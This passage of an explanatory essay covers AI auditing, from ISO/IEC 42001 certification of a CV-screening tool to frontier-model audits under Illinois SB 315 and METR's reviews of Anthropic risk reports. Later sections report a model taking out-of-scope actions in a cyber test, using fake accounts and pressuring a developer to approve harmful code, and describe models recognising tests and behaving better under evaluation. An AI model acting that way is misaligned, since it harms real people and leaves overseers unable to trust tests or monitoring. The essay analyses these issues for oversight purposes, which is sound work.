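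The certification body has six months from the last day of stage 2 to verify that a major nonconformity has been corrected. If it cannot, it has to conduct stage 2 again, which would take about seven more auditor-days at the CV firm. The limit prevents the decision from being based on old evidence, but it can leave little time. A firm that releases a new version every quarter may have only one or two releases to show by the deadline. ISO/IEC 42006 does require time for evaluating corrective actions in addition to the calculated audit days.

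Someone who took no part in the audit decides on the certificate, using the audit report, the firm's responses and the team's recommendation. This person may have only general knowledge of the subject if another employee with an auditor's qualifications has reviewed the report. This separation helps guard against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client. It is less effective at catching careless work, because the decision-maker relies on what the auditors wrote down. If the auditors had never compared the model files, the decision-maker would probably not have known anything was missing.

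### Reading the certificate

A certificate gives the client's name and sites, the standard and its edition, the certification body and an identification code. An employer thinking of buying the CV tool should look most closely at these entries.

| Entry | Example | What the employer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and support of CV-screening software, and its use in the firm's own recruitment | Without the last phrase, the certificate would not cover the firm's recruiters |
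| Statement of applicability | Version 5 | Which version to request, to see what controls the firm left out |
| Dates | Granted 1 March 2027, expires 28 February 2030 | When the certificate runs out, but not whether it is still in force |
| Notice | The certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services | Nobody has certified the tool |

The certificate does not have to list the tool's version number, its test results or any open minor nonconformities. Employers can ask the certification body whether the certificate is still valid, and the body normally has to tell them. Asking is worthwhile because a copy in a sales brochure won't show a later suspension.

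The firm may write on its website that a named certification body has certified its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001, but it may not advertise "certified AI".

### One visit a year

The certificate lasts three years. The certification body makes a surveillance visit in each of the first two years and audits the whole management system again before the certificate expires. The first visit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. For information-security certificates, a surveillance visit usually takes about a third as long as the initial audit. At that rate, the auditors would have four or five days at the CV firm to look at changes, complaints, internal audits, earlier nonconformities and the firm's use of its certificate.

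If the visit goes well, the team leader's conclusion is enough to keep the certificate in force. Someone independent has to review the case only if there is a major nonconformity or another possible reason for suspension. A suspension makes the certificate temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. If the client has not solved the problem by the deadline, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

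Suppose the firm starts retraining the model every week, so that by the next visit it has released about 52 versions. A certificate for one version of the tool would be out of date within days. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is less fragile because it covers the process, but the auditors then have to find out whether the process worked all 52 times. If three releases skipped the accuracy test and the auditors pick ten releases at random, the chance that they miss all three is

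(42 × 41 × 40) / (52 × 51 × 50) ≈ 0.52

With a sample of 25, the chance is still 13%. It is better to query all 52 release records for a test result, then spend the time on versions with odd results.

If a supplier replaces the model behind the tool, the firm's release log will not show the change. Ema and colleagues regard yearly audits as normal but would adjust the interval to the risk and the speed of technical change. Under ISO/IEC 42006, certification bodies are also to adapt their surveillance to the client's AI risks. More frequent visits would help, but about four new versions would still appear between monthly visits. The table compares four other remedies.

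| Remedy | What the client does | What the auditor or authority does | Where it has been used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report changes | Reports major changes without delay | Decides whether to bring an audit forward | Accredited certification of management systems |
| Planned changes under the EU AI Act | Describes future changes in the technical documentation | A notified body assesses them, if one is involved | Not yet, as the high-risk duties do not apply |
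| Predetermined change control plan | Submits the planned changes, tests and risks for approval | The US Food and Drug Administration reviews the plan before sale | Medical devices in the United States |
| Continuous monitoring | Measures agreed indicators and reports when one crosses a limit | Checks the measurements and responds to alerts | Billing systems and cloud services |

The client's duty to report covers anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard, such as a new owner, the departure of key technical staff or a major change to a process. Replacing the client's own model with a supplier's would probably count, but a routine retraining would not. Reporting takes little work and suits rare, large changes. It depends on the client noticing the change and reporting it honestly, so it fails if a supplier replaces the model without telling the client.

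### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified high-risk system, even if the system stays with its current customer. For a system that continues to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

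The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that this exception is for systems that adapt automatically. Retraining the CV tool every Monday may fall outside it, but the engineers can probably rely on the definition itself, which excludes any planned change.

CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, applies the rule to a hiring tool in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A retailer buys a tool that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification. If so, the retailer would become the tool's provider and have to carry out the new conformity assessment.

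CERRE finds other changes harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or adjust the scoring weights and cut-off in the vendor's settings. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. The classification depends largely on which changes were foreseen in the initial assessment, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. If the CV firm wrote that it "may retrain the model on any suitable data", it could claim to have planned almost anything. A better plan would limit retraining to the same kinds of job and the same training method, and bar the release of any version that agrees with the recruiters' panel on less than 90% of applications.

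No outsider has to approve this plan, because the firm assesses its own tool. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the self-assessment procedure in Annex VI has no equivalent of the continuing surveillance that notified bodies carry out under Annex VII.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each weekly version agrees with recruiters 0.1 percentage points less often than the one before. A test on 1,000 applications has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so each version would look as good as the last. But after 52 weeks, agreement would have fallen from 92% to 86.8%. The firm should therefore compare every new version with the one it originally assessed as well as with last week's.

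CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have together become a substantial modification, though it concedes that this would add to the burden on companies. It wants most routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. The argument is sound, even though Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule, are among the members that gave support or input to the series. A provider that had to repeat the whole assessment after each retraining might leave an outdated model in use. The burden may also be lighter than providers fear. CERRE notes that under the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect.

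In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends using medical-device regulators' existing guidance on software changes as a model. That guidance includes worked examples and a flowchart.

### Change plans approved before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a stricter form of advance planning to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, an option Congress wrote into law in December 2022. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and install each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but it cannot use the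 plan to release a version that fails the agreed tests.

In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA cited an early example from 2020, Caption Guidance, a program that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

The reviewer has to judge a method for producing models that do not exist yet, much as an IT auditor judges the design of a control. Someone must still check later that the manufacturer followed the plan, just as an auditor tests operating effectiveness. The CV firm could write such a plan into its release procedure, and its certification body could check at each visit whether the firm had followed it. For a model retrained every week, this is probably the best of the four remedies, because it sets the pass marks before anyone knows the results.

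A planned change can still cause harm elsewhere. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it under a plan declared in advance and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The risk scores now mean something different, so the alarm system may work less well, although nobody has changed it. Similarly, an employer that combines the CV tool's score with another company's personality test result would need to check the combination after each update.

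### Monitoring between visits

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, argue that a one-time inspection is inconclusive for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque. They call for an assessment of the organisation as well as the system, and for continuous surveillance of the system in use. They are right about a model that changes every week, but their position seems too strong for a frozen model, because a good test of it remains informative as long as its applications stay similar.

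One of their concerns is a feedback loop, which could easily arise in the CV tool because the firm retrains the model on recruiters' decisions to invite or reject applicants. If recruiters rarely open applications marked "not recommended", those applicants are not invited, and the next version learns that rejecting them was correct. The tool's rate of agreement with recruiters then rises even if the tool gets worse. The firm needs a regular sample of applications that recruiters judge without seeing the score.

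The firm and its certification body could agree on triggers such as these.

| Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model file on every server, daily | No matching release record | Restore the approved version and inform the certification body |
| Verdicts on 200 fixed CVs, daily between releases | More than ten verdicts change | Ask the supplier what changed and run the full accuracy test |
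| Recommendation rates for women and men, monthly | Ratio below 0.8 | Look for the cause |
| Agreement with a panel on 1,000 new applications, quarterly | Below 88% | Withdraw the version |

The 200 fixed CVs can reveal that a supplier has replaced its model, even if the supplier doesn't announce the change. If the model's outputs vary randomly, the firm must first measure how many verdicts change on an ordinary day. The panel takes the most time. If three recruiters each spend a minute on each of the 1,000 applications, the work takes 50 hours, which is reasonable every quarter but not every week.

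If a firm checked twenty indicators every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would get about one false alarm a week, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Setting the alarm limits so that each indicator had a 0.1% chance would reduce this to about one a year, but the firm would then take longer to notice a real decline.

Continuous auditing is well established in information-systems audit. In a 1991 paper, Vasarhelyi and Halper described a system at AT&T's Bell Laboratories that monitored a large billing system and alerted auditors to anomalies. FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, has required providers to report vulnerability scans every month between annual assessments. Most checks on the CV tool are harder because they need the judgement of three recruiters, whereas a program can check whether a bill adds up.

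The certification body also has to stay independent of the firm it audits. If the CV firm relied on the auditors' alerts to run its service, the auditors would in effect be operating one of the controls they were supposed to audit. The firm should do the monitoring itself, and the auditors should have read-only access to the results and check samples of them against the original records.

### Who answers for harm

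Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the client remains responsible for meeting the standard, and the certification body is responsible for its own decisions. Applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected would normally bring discrimination claims against the employer, and perhaps against the CV firm. The certificate would be a weak defence, because a management-system audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

Jacobs and colleagues warn that the CE marking does not protect a provider from product liability either. The EU's new product liability directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for missing a job interview.

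ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to have insurance or an equivalent arrangement that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss. The amount must be in proportion to their clients' turnover. Turnover is a crude measure of possible harm, because a company with modest turnover can score a million applicants a year. A note to the clause partly addresses this by stating that the clients' AI systems also affect the potential for damage.

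The same note states that the insurance covers only damage from breaches of "organizational obligations" that result from non-compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification, and that it is not product liability cover. The wording is awkward, but it means that the insurance does not cover every fault in a certified company's AI. If the auditors had seen the four untested releases and recommended the certificate anyway, a customer who lost money as a result might have a claim against the certification body, depending on national law.

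Ema and colleagues worry that auditors could face too much liability. In their example, an auditor issues a clean opinion on the safety of a self-driving car's AI, which then causes an accident. Even a careful auditor can be wrong, and very few people would do the work if they had to pay for every such accident. They therefore suggest considering exemptions from liability or an insurance system. The concern is realistic because auditors are already scarce and a single accident could cost far more than an audit fee.

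However, a full exemption would remove one of the few financial reasons auditors have to be strict with paying clients. Liability for negligence is a better compromise, because an auditor who worked carefully and still missed a fault would not have to pay. The French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable for ignoring warning signs in PIP's records, but did not expect it to guarantee every implant. The law can also cap damages, as Germany does for ordinary negligence by financial auditors. Insurance would make the remaining risk bearable, although it weakens the incentive to be careful if careless auditors pay the same premium.

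Negligence is harder to judge in AI auditing than in accounting, where a court can compare the auditor's work with detailed professional standards. Nobody has yet settled how many releases an AI auditor should check or how many CVs to test. Even a careful auditor therefore cannot be sure of winning in court, and an insurer will probably charge more because of that uncertainty.

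## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

An auditor can judge the CV tool by comparing its outputs with recruiters' decisions, because the tool does one job. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make general-purpose models that write software, answer medical questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The most capable of these are called "frontier" models, a term Brundage and colleagues apply to any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Auditors can check such a company's release log and access controls much as they would at the CV firm, but judging the model is far harder.

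### Why these audits are harder

The CV firm's auditor can draw a random sample from the applications that customers received, but no comparable sample exists for a general-purpose model, because its users keep finding new uses for it. A model could also do damage before its release, since the company's engineers may already be using it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to cover internal use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. They list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

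There is hardly any past data on the worst outcomes. To rule out a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks, an auditor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Ruling out one that happens once in 100 million tasks takes about 300 million such tests, yet a model that handled a billion tasks a year would fail that way ten times. Auditors therefore have to argue indirectly, from what the model can do, how it tends to behave and whether the company's safeguards would stop it.

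Auditors also have few agreed pass marks. Someone auditing a hiring tool can at least borrow the four-fifths rule, but no such rule exists for the risk of humans losing control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. They do publish results from alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

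Finally, the auditor has to protect the developer's secrets. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without safeguards, and details of the training would help competitors. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has described two attacks on its systems. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May they probed its public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An auditor with access to unreleased models probably needs security about as good as the developer's, which a small organisation may struggle to afford.

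### What three states require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to "large frontier developers". These companies have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with their affiliates. The computing threshold may miss some powerful models because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

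Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law uses the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The Illinois law differs mainly in its audit requirement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the safety framework and the audit |
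| Large developers must publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Latham & Watkins (2026) confirm that the other two laws have no equivalent audit duty. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a step from company disclosure to independent verification.

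### What an Illinois auditor will examine

The auditor has to determine whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a published framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

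The framework must set out the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its precautions, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from using them internally. Because the company chooses the thresholds, a company with lax rules could easily follow them and get a clean report, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001.

However, Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. An audit of compliance with the whole section should therefore cover the company's public statements. If a company announced that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor would have to examine the evidence for that claim as well as check that someone had signed the release form. The law will probably improve on a paperwork check only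 if auditors take this part of the job seriously.

The Act gives auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors have no such right. But the company may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises, and may forbid them to copy it or take notes. These precautions are understandable, but under the Act, audits are also expected to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and auditors normally keep working papers so that others can check how they reached their findings. Without notes, an auditor would find it hard to show later that the work was careful.

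The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Auditors need demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but Section 10 does not require accreditation or state approval. The report must include any recommendations for correcting material deviations, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 forbids auditors to recommend specific solutions. Recommendations are useful to the company, but an auditor that returns the following year might be checking whether its own advice worked.

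Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. By contrast, reports under ISO/IEC 42006 stay confidential. Section 10 sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

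Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, so the published findings will probably matter more than the fines.

### The White House accord and the federal bill

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House containing four safety commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim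 to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have not agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish. Each company is to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts work on time will have to agree on other criteria with the company or wait for the standards.

The word "auditor" may also mean little here. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the September pledge as one to work with external "auditors or evaluators". An evaluator can measure what a model can do without judging whether the result is acceptable. Unless the companies publish the scope and criteria of the work, outsiders will learn very little from the news that all six have hired someone.

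Congress could still replace the state laws. The federal FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a reworking of the FRONTIER Act, with some provisions tougher and others softer. He doubts it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

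Illinois's SB 315 allows a company to comply by following a designated federal law or guidance document, but only if the law or document requires independent audits about as strict or stricter. A federal law that overrode the act would not have to meet this condition. If Congress passed such a law before 2028, the first compulsory audits of frontier developers might never take place.

### METR's review of a risk report

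Outsiders already review some of these companies' safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses several ways in which the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5, a released model, and another that the report calls Model 2.

The section bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. It also claims that Anthropic is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's ability to tell whether a model is misaligned.

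In October, three METR researchers reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material omitted from the public version. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

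METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But it based this judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

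Someone can agree with a conclusion and still think the method behind it is poor. Suppose an outsider believes beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. The company's method gives a reassuring answer 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 80% of the time when it is high. After a reassuring answer, the chance that the risk is high is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086

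or about 8.6%, so the answer has hardly changed anything. If the method gave false reassurance only 10% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1.2%. The figures are invented, but they show why METR's doubt about detecting a higher risk matters so much. An argument from limited abilities also expires. It could be sound for the models of July 2026 and fail for the next generation, and by then the company would need evidence about alignment and safeguards that METR did not find in the report.

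In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict on a section of Anthropic's February report about whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, but METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

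### What more access changed

METR's access has varied widely. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. In October 2026, the reviewers had only the internal report. That same month, Anthropic announced it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

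Fuller access led to a sharper disagreement. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt precautions while the danger is still small, so the two findings are compatible. The August risk report had also updated a threshold for the automation of AI research, which shows how much control a developer has over the criteria it must meet.

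Readers, however, could see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list in general terms what it could and could not discuss. But METR stated that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers had to trust its judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

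Cotra objects to this kind of arrangement because researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Brundage and colleagues, who doubt that publication alone can create trust, accept more secrecy. Their position is reasonable for an established kind of audit, since few investors need to see a company's invoices if they trust the accounting rules. Frontier auditing has no such rules yet, and other researchers would need to see the evidence to develop them. Companies could publish the evidence later, once competitors had little to gain from it.

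### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may learn to distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better when it recognises a test. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

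If a model can recognise when it is being tested, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use, and more tests of the same kind don't help much. Suppose a model behaves well in all 3,000 of an auditor's tests. Normally the auditor could rule out a misbehaviour rate above about 0.1%. If the model recognised 90% of the tests and always behaved well when it did, only the other 300 would be evidence about real use, and the limit would rise to about 1%. If the model recognised every test, the auditor would have learned only how it behaves in tests.

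A bad result is usually more informative than a good one, because it shows that the model is capable of the behaviour being tested for. It still needs careful interpretation, since a model might behave worse in a test if it assumed that nothing in it was real.

In a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, which it thought might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later draft, agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

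A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, led to a dispute of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it usually did then. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code.

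Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models detected the test. If training made the models safer, customers will benefit, but a model that behaved better only because it detected the test might not have improved in ordinary use.

Auditors can partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests by making the tests resemble ordinary work and by examining records of real use. At the CV firm, they would use an ordinary customer account for similar reasons. They can also use white-box access to look for signs inside the model that it has recognised a test. None of these methods is certain to work, so an auditor should report how often the model appeared to recognise the tests, and give less weight to good results where it did.

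### Levels of assurance

METR's October and November reviews differed greatly in depth, but a reader who saw only their conclusions could easily miss this. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can speak to | Reliance on the company and access | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
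| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Enough access to rule out such deception | Not yet feasible |

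Auditors should get more access when the audit has a broader scope or aims for a higher level of assurance. This access can include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, minutes of management decisions and interviews with staff. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share, although the auditors would need a way to check the summaries.

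Suppose a company claims it has trained no model more capable than those on a list it gives the auditor. At AAL-1, the auditor might test the listed models and take the list on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview engineers and compare the list with the company's computing records, which might reveal an unexplained month of heavy use. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to consider that the company might have edited those records, and would need measurements the company could not alter. PIP's auditors faced a similar problem, because PIP had deleted purchases of unapproved gel from its database.

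METR's October review relied entirely on a document the developer wrote, so it could offer little protection against deception. Employee-like access comes closer to AAL-2, but would have to cover risks across the company to qualify.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, METR's October conclusion could lapse as soon as Anthropic trained a markedly more capable model. For the same reason, they want to combine periodic audits with reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. The CV firm's monitoring of its model files works on the same principle.

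### Who should do the auditing

Established assessment firms, such as certification bodies and large consultancies, have trained auditors, standard procedures and enough staff to cover several companies at once. Anthropic is already working with the consultancy Accenture. These firms can hire the technical experts they lack, as SB 315 allows. But they are best at checking work against settled standards, and frontier AI has few. Without such standards, their audits could become what Brundage and colleagues call a checkbox exercise. As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists fund published assessments of the quality of audits and auditors. To increase the supply of auditors, they also want an accreditation programme with several grades of certificate and endorsements for particular specialties.

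Specialist evaluators know the models better than traditional auditors do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Few traditional auditors could have made this assessment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that every frontier company give such evaluators permanent employee-like access, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

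Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR staff from auditing Anthropic. He also considers METR too small and points out that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

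METR has published findings that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company may have crossed one of its own thresholds, which suggests that METR doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. Friendship can still affect a reviewer's judgement without anyone noticing, though, and the objection about access is hard to answer. Anthropic gives access voluntarily, whereas a bank can't turn its supervisors away because it dislikes their questions. Anthropic thinks that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator that needs voluntary access depends on the company to some degree.

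Another option is to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American non-profit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Contributors to their paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that might carry out these audits or be supervised by the body.

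A body closer to true self-regulation could be modelled on FINRA, the organisation that supervises American brokers and is itself overseen by the financial regulator. An industry body can hire experts at market salaries and change its rules quickly. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single firm can easily control it. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and if two or three threatened to leave, the body would find it hard to be strict.

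Governments can compel a company to open its files, and public inspectors have no client to please. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. They think California will need a stronger system for evaluation and assessment, and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

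Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough. Experts also move between the companies and the people who advise on regulating them. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, another works for California's emergency services office, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work in either direction.

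The best arrangement would probably combine specialists' knowledge with a government's legal powers. The experiment in Gujarat suggests how, because Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the factories' audits were also compulsory. The state could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each company, pay them from a levy on the industry and have a second team repeat some of the tests. With so few companies to audit, this would not cost much by the industry's standards. But Illinois would have to amend SB 315, which lets each company choose its auditor.
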